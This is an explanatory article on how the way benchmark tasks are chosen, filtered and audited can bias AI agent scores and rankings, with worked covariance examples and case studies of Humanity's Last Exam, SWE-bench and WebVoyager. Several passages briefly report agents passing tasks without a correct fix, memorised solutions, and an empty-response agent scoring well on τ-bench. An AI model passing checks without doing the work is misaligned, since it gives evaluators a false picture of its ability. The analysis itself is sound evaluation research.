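# Selection bias in agent benchmarks: choosing tasks from user workflows before any agent is tested

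## How the choice of tasks biases a benchmark

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job over many steps, such as clicking on a page or running code, and uses the result of each step to decide what to do next. Developers and researchers compare agents by testing them on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. A benchmark can hold only a small share of the tasks people might give an agent, and its builders often choose them based partly on how existing agents perform. They may keep a task because a model failed it, or drop one because no agent solved it. Selection bias is the error that arises when a task's chance of being included is related to how well some agent does on it. It can make every agent look better or worse than it is, and it can put the wrong agent first. *WebFactory* (2026), a paper on training web agents, claims to prevent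 selection bias by defining tasks from users' workflows before any agent runs.

### The parts of an agent benchmark

*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) simulates four electronics shops stocked with 4,421 real product offers. In one task, the agent must find and buy the cheapest offer for a particular motherboard. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a *task* as a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. The *grader*, the logic that marks the outcome, compares what the agent bought with a list of correct offers and counts the task as complete only if the two match exactly.

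The *scaffold* is the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. In WebMall, the scaffold gives the model a text outline of the current page, a screenshot, or both. It allows up to 50 steps per task, and some versions add a notepad where the model can store the offers it has found. Model and scaffold together make up the *agent*, so the same model in two scaffolds counts as two agents, and their performance can differ greatly. In results that Peeters and colleagues added in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 63% of the cheapest-product searches with the page outline and the notepad, and 37% with screenshots alone. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, concludes that a leaderboard row describes a whole configuration. A claim about the model alone would need tests of several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold.

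The *task set* is the set of tasks used to compute the score, 91 in this case. The *target population* is every task a reader wants the score to apply to. For a shopping benchmark, that might be all the comparison shopping people would give to an agent, or only comparison shopping for electronics. A large part of the difficulty is that nobody has a list of either population.

A benchmark score is an average over a set of tasks, and it is only as general as that set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed list of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Someone choosing a shopping assistant wants to know its generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars because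 the benchmark's questions are only a sample, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. But the wider error bars only account for chance in the sampling. If the builder's procedure favoured some tasks over others, the whole interval is shifted by that bias.

### The covariance identity

Survey statisticians have a formula for how far off it sits, because pollsters face the same problem when some people are likelier than others to answer. Give every task in the target population two numbers. Let p be the probability that a given agent succeeds on it, and let π be its *inclusion probability*, the chance that it ends up in the task set. Then

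expected score ≈ mean(p) + Cov(π, p) / mean(π)

where the means and the covariance run over the whole target population. The first term is the success rate the reader wants to know. The second is the selection bias. Bethlehem (2012), in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, gives this result for surveys, with people in place of tasks and their probability of responding in place of π.

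The identity comes from dividing the expected number of tasks the agent solves, which is the sum of π × p, by the expected number of tasks in the set, which is the sum of π. The ratio is mean(πp) / mean(π), and substituting the definition Cov(π, p) = mean(πp) − mean(π) × mean(p) gives the identity. It is approximate only because the size of the set may vary between draws, and it is exact if the builder fixes the size in advance. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, state a version for a sample that already exists, in which π is replaced with 1 for a task in the sample and 0 for a task outside it. The error is then exactly the covariance divided by the fraction of the population in the sample.

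The bias is zero when π is the same for every task, or when it varies but is uncorrelated with p. A builder can therefore include a disproportionate number of laptop purchases without biasing the benchmark, provided that agents do about as well on them as on other tasks. Bias arises when the selection rule favors tasks on which agents are more likely to succeed, or more likely to fail.

Adding tasks does not remove the bias if they are chosen the same way. If a builder doubles the task set by repeating the same procedure, every π doubles, and so do the covariance and the mean, so their ratio is unchanged. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) demonstrated this on a dataset of conversations in which users had graded every response from a language model, so the true averages were known. The researchers drew samples in which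 responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then estimated satisfaction as if the samples were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

In that failure, the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome was only 0.029, and the sample was 5% of the population. The identity that Kim and Wang give implies that the error equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the outcome times the square root of (1/f − 1), where f is the sampled fraction. For pass-or-fail tasks with a true success rate of 60%, the standard deviation is about 0.49. A correlation of 0.029 in a 5% sample then shifts the score by about 6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

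Nobody can calculate the formula for a real benchmark, because π is unknown for the tasks that were left out. Kawano and colleagues point out that one cannot identify the selection process, or confirm a correction for it, from the graded sample. The formula is mostly useful for working out whether a given practice raises or lowers the score, and whether it affects two agents equally.

### Biased scores and biased rankings

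For two agents A and B, subtracting one identity from the other gives the error in the gap between them:

error in the gap ≈ Cov(π, pA − pB) / mean(π)

Only the *difference* between the agents matters here. Suppose half the tasks in the target population are of type X, where A succeeds 90% of the time and B 50%, and half are of type Y, where A succeeds 30% of the time and B 70%. Both agents have a true score of 60%. If a builder includes every Y task but only half of the X tasks, the set is one-third X and two-thirds Y, so A scores (90 + 2 × 30) / 3 = 50% and B scores (50 + 2 × 70) / 3 = 63%. The identity gives the same answer. The mean of π is 0.75, and its covariance is −0.075 with A's success and +0.025 with B's. Dividing each covariance by the mean shows that A loses 10 points and B gains a little over 3.

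| Task set | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 60% | 60% | Tie |
| Every Y, half of X | 50% | 63% | B leads by 13 points |
| Every X, half of Y | 70% | 57% | A leads by 13 points |

No grader made a mistake in any row, and each score is a correct average over its own task set.

Selection can also shift both agents' scores without changing the difference between them. Suppose that half the tasks within each type are long, and that both agents score 10 points below their average on long tasks and 10 points above it on short ones. If a builder discards every short task, both agents score 50%. Each score is now 10 points too low as an estimate for the target population, but the agents remain tied because length affects A and B equally, so the covariance of π with the difference between their scores is zero.

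The choice of tasks can also reverse the order of two agents without changing their average score. Suppose agent C succeeds on 95% of X tasks and 35% of Y tasks, while agent D succeeds on 30% and 90%. With the true mix of half X and half Y, C leads 65% to 60%. If the benchmark keeps every Y task but only half of the X tasks, D leads 70% to 55%. The two agents' combined average is 62.5% in both cases, so someone who checked only whether the benchmark had become harder overall would miss the reversal. Huang proposes measuring how vulnerable a lead is by finding the smallest shift in the task mix that would erase it. (Huang's "sign-flip radius" is twice that shift, since it counts both the weight removed and the weight added.) For C and D, moving about 4 percentage points of the mix from X to Y is enough.

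The ranking of real agents can change with the type of task. In WebMall, giving GPT-5.4 a notepad as well as the page outline raised its completion rate on cheapest-product searches from 54% to 63%, but lowered it on searches from vague descriptions from 64% to 55%. If the two groups are weighted equally, the agents are nearly level, at 59.4% without the notepad and 59.0% with it. If the vague searches get twice the weight, the agent without the notepad leads by 3.5 points, and if the price searches do, the agent with it leads by 2.7. These gaps are uncertain because the benchmark spreads 91 tasks over five groups. In the group for complete shopping trips, every published score is a multiple of 12.5 points, so the notepad's apparent gain there, from 62.5% to 75%, probably comes from one task.

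Older work on image recognition shows how much the selection of test items can shift overall scores. ImageNet-v2 was an attempt to replicate ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, and models lost about 11.7 points of accuracy on the new version. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to statistical bias in the replication procedure, which had used a noisy human measure of image quality to match the two datasets. Correcting for that bias left about 3.6 points unexplained.

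Evidence on rankings is harder to interpret. Huang recalculated the scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories, so that each repository counted equally. Some scores moved by as much as 12 points. But of the 45 pairs of agents in the top ten, only one was "target-sensitive", meaning that reweighting changed the comparison by more than uncertainty could explain. In 39 pairs, the data could not establish a meaningful lead for either agent. This is a weak test of selection bias because reweighting can only use tasks already in the benchmark.

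### Other errors, and where the agents get in

Three other problems can distort the same score. Sampling noise comes from which tasks a fair draw happens to pick, and unlike selection bias it shrinks as the task set grows. Grading errors are wrong marks on tasks already in the set. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some requests were deliberately impossible and doing nothing counted as success. Train-test contamination occurs when benchmark data gets into a model's training data, which raises p itself. This problem prompted the US government programme of hidden test sets described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

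Selection bias can enter while the builder is still drafting the task list, because agents can influence which tasks go on it. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), language models write new benchmark tasks using existing agents' scores as a target and records of those agents' attempts as design material. A milder form is common in product teams. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is sensible advice for a team that wants to improve its own agent. The same list would be a poor way to compare that agent with a rival's, because every task comes from a failure, quite possibly one by the team's own agent.

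After collecting candidate tasks, a benchmark builder may filter them by results. Adversarial filtering keeps the tasks that a chosen model gets wrong, and a solvability filter keeps those that some person, script or agent has completed. Both filters make π depend directly on whether an attempt at the task succeeded.

Repairing tasks after pilot runs can also bias a benchmark, though this is less obvious and harder to object to. Anthropic says that a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a frontier model is usually a sign of a broken task. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to inspect the outliers in pilot runs, since consistent failure on an easy task may mean that the task is impossible. Peeters and colleagues refined WebMall's tasks and solutions over several runs of baseline agents, along with human trials. Benchmarks would be worse without this work, but builders are more likely to notice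 the faults that make their pilot agents fail. If those agents happen to read an ambiguous instruction as the builder intended, the instruction stays in and may later cause an agent that reads it differently to fail. It is unknown whether this has favoured any agents in WebMall.

Finally, a builder may drop tasks after seeing the results, often to save money. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested ways of shrinking a benchmark while preserving its ranking of agents. One, a greedy procedure, picks tasks using the results of agents already tested. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, its reduced set produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the full one, where 1 means an identical order. But in the worst cases the correlation fell as low as 0.48 on SciCode and 0.56 on Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites. Every method did somewhat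 poorly on SciCode because it has few tasks of medium difficulty, so the Online Mind2Web result is better evidence of the risk in choosing tasks this way. Ndzomga attributes the failures to overfitting, meaning that the tasks suit the agents whose results were used to choose them, and the ranking is less accurate when different agents are tested.

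## Keeping the tasks that a model fails

Some builders discard the tasks that current models can already do, because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that had once been hard for them. Scores that high leave little room to measure progress. If five agents all score between 96% and 98% on 500 tasks, the best agent completes at most ten more tasks than the worst.

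Removing a task that every agent solves spreads their scores out but does not change their ranking, because the task adds the same amount to every score. However, a builder cannot run every agent that people will later compare, since some do not exist yet. Adversarial filtering therefore keeps the tasks that one model or a few models fail, and its effect on the ranking depends on which models the builder chose.

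### Filtering a pool, or writing until the model fails

Some builders filter an existing pool of items. In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used a language model to generate variations of the sentences in BBNLI, a test of social bias. They then tested three other models on these variations and kept the items that at least one of the three models got wrong.

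Other builders ask people to write new questions and accept a question only if the models fail it. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam this way, with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers, and $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. They logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The public exam has 2,500 questions.

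The damage is easier to check when tasks are filtered from a pool, because the discarded items still exist. A researcher can score every model on the full pool and on the surviving items, and see how much the filter changed each score. When people instead write questions until the model fails, there is no full pool to compare against. A rejected draft may be an earlier version of an accepted question, and writers learn what defeats the model as they work. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of answer choices when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. This removes lucky guesses, but it also makes the final wording depend on which models happened to guess correctly.

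### The penalty on the filtering model

Suppose a builder runs agent A once on every task and keeps only the tasks it fails. A task on which A succeeds with probability p then survives with probability 1 − p, which takes the place of π in the covariance identity. If A tries the surviving tasks again,

expected retest score ≈ mean(p(1 − p)) / mean(1 − p)

The numerator is the share of all tasks that A fails on the first run and passes on the second. The denominator is the share that it fails on the first run. Expanding the numerator gives an equivalent form:

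expected retest score ≈ mean(p) − Var(p) / (1 − mean(p))

The penalty therefore depends on how much A's chance of success varies from task to task. Two agents can have the same true score of 60% and be affected very differently. An agent with a 60% chance on every task will still average 60% when retested on the tasks it failed, because those tasks are no harder for it than the others. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest will score zero.

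Agent A from the earlier example lies between these extremes. It succeeds on 90% of X tasks and 30% of Y tasks, so the filter keeps 10% of the X tasks and 70% of the Y tasks. The remaining set is one-eighth X and seven-eighths Y. A's score falls from 60% to 37.5%, while B, which is better at Y, rises from 60% to 67.5%. The agents were tied before the builder used A as the filter, and B now leads by 30 points.

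The penalty also applies to agents that the builder never ran. For any other agent, it equals the covariance between that agent's success and A's, divided by 1 − mean(p) for A. For example, agent E succeeds on 85% of X tasks and 35% of Y tasks. It has nearly the same weaknesses as A, so the filter cuts its score from 60% to about 41%. A team that filters tasks with its own baseline agent may therefore lower the scores of everyone else who builds on the same model.

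Filtering with several dissimilar models spreads the penalty among them, but how well this works depends on the rule for combining their results. The table assumes that each model runs once per task and that the runs' outcomes on a given task are independent.

| A task stays if | Share of tasks kept | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| A fails | 40% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 41.3% |
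| A and an identical copy of A both fail | 25% | 31.2% | 69.6% | 36.0% |
| A and B both fail | 13% | 41.5% | 66.2% | 44.6% |
| At least one of A and B fails | 67% | 54.6% | 61.8% | 55.5% |

Adding a copy of A makes the comparison worse, widening B's lead to 38 points. Adding B helps only a little if tasks are kept only when both agents fail, but it cuts the lead to 7 points if tasks are kept when either agent fails. However, the second rule keeps two-thirds of the tasks, so the benchmark becomes only slightly harder.

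### The experiment by Phang and colleagues

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects on 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used each model in turn as the filter, or *adversary*, and scored all 18 on the examples that remained. Two of their four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

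The filtering algorithm, AFLite, removes examples that are easy to predict from the adversary's internal representation of them. It works as follows:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data, then use it to convert every example into a list of numbers.
2. Fit 64 weak classifiers, which are simple predictors that see only those numbers, each on a different random subset of the training examples.
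3. Have each classifier predict the answers to the evaluation examples and to the training examples outside its subset.
4. Remove every evaluation example that at least 75% of the classifiers got right. Apply the same threshold to the training examples, but remove only the most predictable ones, up to a fixed cap.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until a round removes fewer training examples than the cap.

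Earlier researchers had applied AFLite to whole datasets before splitting them. Phang and colleagues changed the procedure so that no weak classifier trained on an evaluation example. They then trained fresh copies of all 18 models on the full training data and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs. A fresh copy of the adversary starts from the same pretrained model but is trained separately. The experiment therefore tests the penalty on a model closely related to the one used for filtering, like E in the example above.

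Filtering made the tests harder, and stronger adversaries generally made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest of the 18 adversaries, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Most models still scored far above chance on the filtered multiple-choice tests.

The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries scrambled the order. On the multiple-choice tests, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. Phang and colleagues suggest that the changes are partly due to close scores. After heavy filtering, scores on MNLI and SNLI bunch between 35% and 45%, so a handful of examples can move a model several places.

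Almost all models fell in the ranking, typically by several places, when the filter was built from their own pretrained base. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. No model rose. Noise is a poor explanation for this pattern, because random reshuffling would have lifted some models.

The filter also tended to keep examples on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each example in MNLI and SNLI, and their agreement averaged 88.5% on the full MNLI set. It was about 91% for the examples that AFLite removed in its first round, and 73% for those that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary. SNLI showed the same pattern. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The distinction matters because a model loses a point when it answers a mislabelled example correctly.

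They suggest that a filter combining several adversaries might avoid putting individual models at a disadvantage and make the ranking more stable, though it would take more computation. It would not solve the problem of disputed examples, because that appeared with every adversary. For those examples, they propose collecting more human answers and scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of answers.

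Phang and colleagues also examined two datasets that people had written against a live model. For ANLI, a harder test of the same kind as MNLI, that model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. In the later rounds, most models scored at chance, or about a third correct, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly lower. A model that found the questions too hard would still score at chance by guessing, so the lower score suggests that the writers had found questions that drew wrong answers from RoBERTa-Large in particular. AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension test, gave broadly similar results. The researchers draw no strong conclusion from this part of the study because only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries for these datasets.

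Their verdict is mixed. They think adversarial construction can be a workable way to make harder tests, provided the tests still cover the skill in question. They advise evaluating a wide range of models and not using the adversary's own score to measure difficulty. The retest formula shows that an adversary can score badly on tasks it failed before even if those tasks are no harder than average for other models.

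Most of the models in this study were text classifiers that give one answer per question, so the size of the penalty may differ for agents. An agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as a page that does not load. These failures are spread evenly across tasks, which makes the penalty smaller. A builder who has run a pilot agent several times on each task can estimate Var(p) and the likely penalty before filtering any tasks.

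Baldini and colleagues filtered with ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BART, and held back ALBERT to test whether the new benchmark would also be harder for a model not used in the filter. ALBERT's accuracy fell from about 96% on the original benchmark to 68.9% on the new one. Their error rates also imply that ALBERT rose from third to first among the four models, but it led RoBERTa by less than two points, so this is weak evidence that filtering penalizes the models used in the filter. ELECTRA's accuracy fell much further, from about 92% to 33.8%. ELECTRA made the most mistakes on the original benchmark, and when a filter keeps every item that at least one model gets wrong, most of the items kept are likely to be ones that the most error-prone model got wrong.

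### Filters in current benchmarks

*Humanity's Last Exam* and *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark released in November 2026, both name the models used to filter their questions. Both consist of single questions, so they test models without an agent's tools.

| Benchmark | Filtering models | A question stays if |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet; also o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions | Every model fails, or all but one on multiple-choice questions |
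| Humanity's First Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | At least one model makes an error in four tries |

When Humanity's Last Exam launched in early 2025, the models used to filter its questions scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the points the models did earn to randomness, since a model may fail a question once and pass it later, as in the retest formula. They also warn that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The questions were also hard for Grok 2, which was not used in the filtering and scored 3.0%.

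Four of the six models that checked the text-only questions came from OpenAI. If those four share weaknesses, requiring all of them to fail would act like the extra copy of A in the table and lower the scores of similar models. The launch scores show no obvious sign of this. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used to filter the questions, had the highest score on the text-only questions, 13.4%. But o3-mini may have been strong enough to lead despite this effect, and there is no unfiltered set to check against.

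Those scores are long out of date. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology, the testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists the full exam as a legacy evaluation. Its main index uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge.

The exam also shows how a failure filter can concentrate mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question is almost certain to pass the filter. Reviewers received about 19 questions for every 100 logged attempts. If 3 of every 100 attempts had involved a wrong key and all of those had passed, they would have made up about 16% of the questions that reviewers received. The reviewers could have caught some of them, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution that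 would take more than five minutes to check.

After audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Neither result shows how much of the problem comes from the filter. That would require a similar audit of the questions it removed because models answered them correctly.

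A filter that keeps only the tasks every model fails can produce a test made largely of judgement calls. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on professional certification questions and found 15 that every model got wrong. Most of the 15 asked for the best or most appropriate option. One asked for an example of a typical gaming input device and offered a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. Some of the others needed specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning, so not all 15 were bad questions.

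*Humanity's First Exam* applies a much more lenient filter to much easier material. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from widely shared social-media posts of leading models making elementary mistakes. They used these and other examples to define categories such as counting and following instructions, then wrote new "seed" questions in each category. A seed had to produce at least one error when five models each tried it four times in May and June 2026. It also had to be easy for people, and a failure had to look absurd. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of a seed and three variations.

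A question can pass this filter without being hard for any model. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 98% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is about one in three. This helps explain why the five best of the 18 models tested scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt. They scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variations.

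Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, and describes even the best model as failing nearly 8% of the time. That figure does not measure how often the model fails on easy questions in general, because it counts any error in a series of attempts, and the seed questions are ones that some model had already gotten wrong. The model would probably make fewer errors on a random sample of equally simple questions.

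Whether the filter affected the order of the models is harder to determine. The panel contained two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so there were fewer chances for a task to be kept because an OpenAI model failed it. But GPT-6.2 Astra may have come first simply because it is newer and more reliable than any model on the panel. Scores on the candidate seeds that all five panel models answered perfectly would help separate these explanations.

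Google DeepMind is also asking the public for tasks that leading models still fail, through a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If those tasks go into a later version of the exam, its contents will depend partly on which models the contestants chose to test.

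## Keeping the tasks that an agent can solve, and dropping tasks after the results

Benchmark builders also have to keep out tasks that nobody can complete. An impossible task lowers every agent's score and doesn't help show which agent is better. Many builders therefore filter tasks for solvability. If an agent does the checking, the filter favors that agent, which is the opposite of the effect of adversarial filtering.

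Suppose a builder runs agent A once on every task and keeps the ones it solves. A task's inclusion probability is then p itself, and the covariance identity gives

expected retest score ≈ mean(p²) / mean(p) = mean(p) + Var(p) / mean(p)

Keeping 90% of the X tasks and 30% of the Y tasks leaves a set that is three-quarters X and one-quarter Y. A's score rises from 60% to 75%, while B's falls from 60% to 55%. The score of agent E, which resembles A, rises to 72.5%. As before, the table treats separate runs on a given task as independent.

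| A task stays if | Share of tasks kept | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| A solves it in one try | 60% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| A solves it at least once in five tries | 92% | 62.8% | 59.1% |
| A or B solves it, with one try each | 87% | 62.8% | 59.1% |
| A person solves it, with a 90% chance on every task | 90% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Giving A five tries cuts its lead from 20 points to under 4, because most Y tasks then enter the benchmark. The extra tries help only because A has some chance on every task. If A can never use a certain kind of menu, every task that needs the menu is left out no matter how many tries A gets, and a rival that handles the menu well gets no credit for it.

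### Checks by people, scripts and agents

A person can check tasks without relying on any agent's success. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes MiniWeb, a benchmark of 369 tasks on 65 synthetic websites. Annotators wrote the tasks and then performed each one while a tool recorded their actions and the requests sent to the server. The first author reviewed every task with its recording and grader, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. Such a check can still shift scores if people and agents struggle with the same tasks, but there is little reason to expect it to favor one agent over another. Because the annotators wrote the instructions themselves, however, their success does not show that a stranger would understand them.

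A scripted reference solution is also independent of the agents under test, unless one of them produced it. Zhu and colleagues recommend an "automatic oracle solver", a program that completes the task to show that the setup works. But a script already contains the answer, so it can pass even when the task description omits something an agent would need. SWE-bench takes its tasks from software issues that developers have already fixed, so every task has a known solution. One task asks for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. The original fix passes because it created that function, but an equally good fix with a different function name fails.

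An agent can expose this kind of gap because it has to work from the instructions, and it is cheaper than a person. But it is the only one of the three checks that ties the task set to a system people may later test. An agent's success is also weaker evidence that a task is fair than it appears. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework the task used. A builder who used GPT-5.2 as the solvability check would have kept that task, and agents without the same memory would have failed it.

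Using agents to check tasks is less of a problem in training data, because nobody ranks agents on it. Pham-Dinh and colleagues generated 3,128 training examples by having a language model write scripts that carry out short web tasks. They kept an attempt only if the success check failed before the script ran and passed afterwards. Benchmark builders could also require the success check to fail before an attempt, whoever checks the tasks, since this catches tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

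### Reviewing only the failures

Some faults are noticed only after testing, and some tasks break after release because a website changes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two language models judged every case, and two groups of people judged 104, including all those on which the models disagreed. The final count was 122 genuine failures, 16 correct results that the grader had rejected, 7 broken tasks and 5 unclear cases.

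Broken tasks therefore made up 4.7% of the failures, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 9.3%. For an agent that fails 40% of the time, that would be about 2% of all attempts. Five of the seven broken tasks came from AssistantBench, which sends agents onto the open web, where they ran into search engines that didn't work and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. The other two came from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark in which one task is to report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery data. Dong and colleagues found no broken tasks among the 70 failures from WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena, which do not rely on the open web.

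The problem can be much larger on live websites. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent that works from screenshots, reports on 100 public tasks. In 13 of them, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the website's. In another 16, the developers' network could not reach the site. These tasks may work for a team in another country. If every team drops the tasks that its own network cannot reach, the teams end up with different task sets.

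Developers have an obvious reason to check their agent's failures for faults like these, but graders also make mistakes in the agent's favor, and reading the failures won't reveal those. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks. The grader wrongly fails 6 of the 60 and wrongly passes 4 of the other 40, so the recorded score is 58%. A reviewer who checks all 42 recorded failures finds the 6 mistakes and raises the score to 64%. The correct score is 60%, so the recorded score was 2 points too low before the review and is 4 points too high after it.

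A random sample of all the attempts avoids this. A reviewer who checks 25 of the 100 will find, on average, 1.5 wrongful failures and 1 wrongful pass. Multiplying these by four adds 6 points to the score and subtracts 4, for an estimate of 60%. The estimate will vary from sample to sample, but it isn't biased upward. The reviewer can also sample passes and failures at different rates and weight the results accordingly. Pham-Dinh and colleagues did this with 120 attempts on MiniWeb and found that their main grader, a language model, graded 92.2% of task outcomes correctly.

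The same asymmetry applies to dropping tasks. A reviewer who checks only failures can find impossible tasks, but not tasks that an agent passes without doing the work. In earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix. Zhu and colleagues also report that weak tests had made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled only failures, so their audit cannot show whether the five benchmarks underrate agents on balance.

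### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that demanded a particular implementation or checked for features the task description left out.

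That percentage applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. If OpenAI had deleted the 82 tasks and kept publishing scores, o3's score would probably have risen more than that of a model that failed on different tasks. Instead, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training.

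OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's next audit, which looked for faults in both directions in the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

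*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Leaving out tasks whose tests were too lenient, OpenAI's two counts are about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

Models evidently pass some of these "broken" tasks. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If every task with overly strict tests or inadequate instructions were impossible, the highest possible pass rate would be about 76%. Some models must be guessing what the tests require or remembering the original code. Dropping the broken tasks would therefore remove successes as well as failures, and an agent that had memorized more of the solutions would gain less from the change.

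### WebVoyager

Each developer who tests an agent on WebVoyager decides separately which tasks to drop. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Maps. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators have not actively maintained it. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed, so anyone who runs the benchmark has to change the task set.

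The company behind Browser Use, an open-source web agent, removed 55 tasks that it considered impossible. Zunic's *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* gives two examples: Apple no longer showed prices for certain products, and there were no suitable recipes for chocolate chip cookies. The company also moved old dates forward by a year. It reported a score of 89.1% on 586 tasks, although removing 55 of the original 643 leaves 588. Akkil and colleagues say that many of the 55 tasks were difficult but not impossible.

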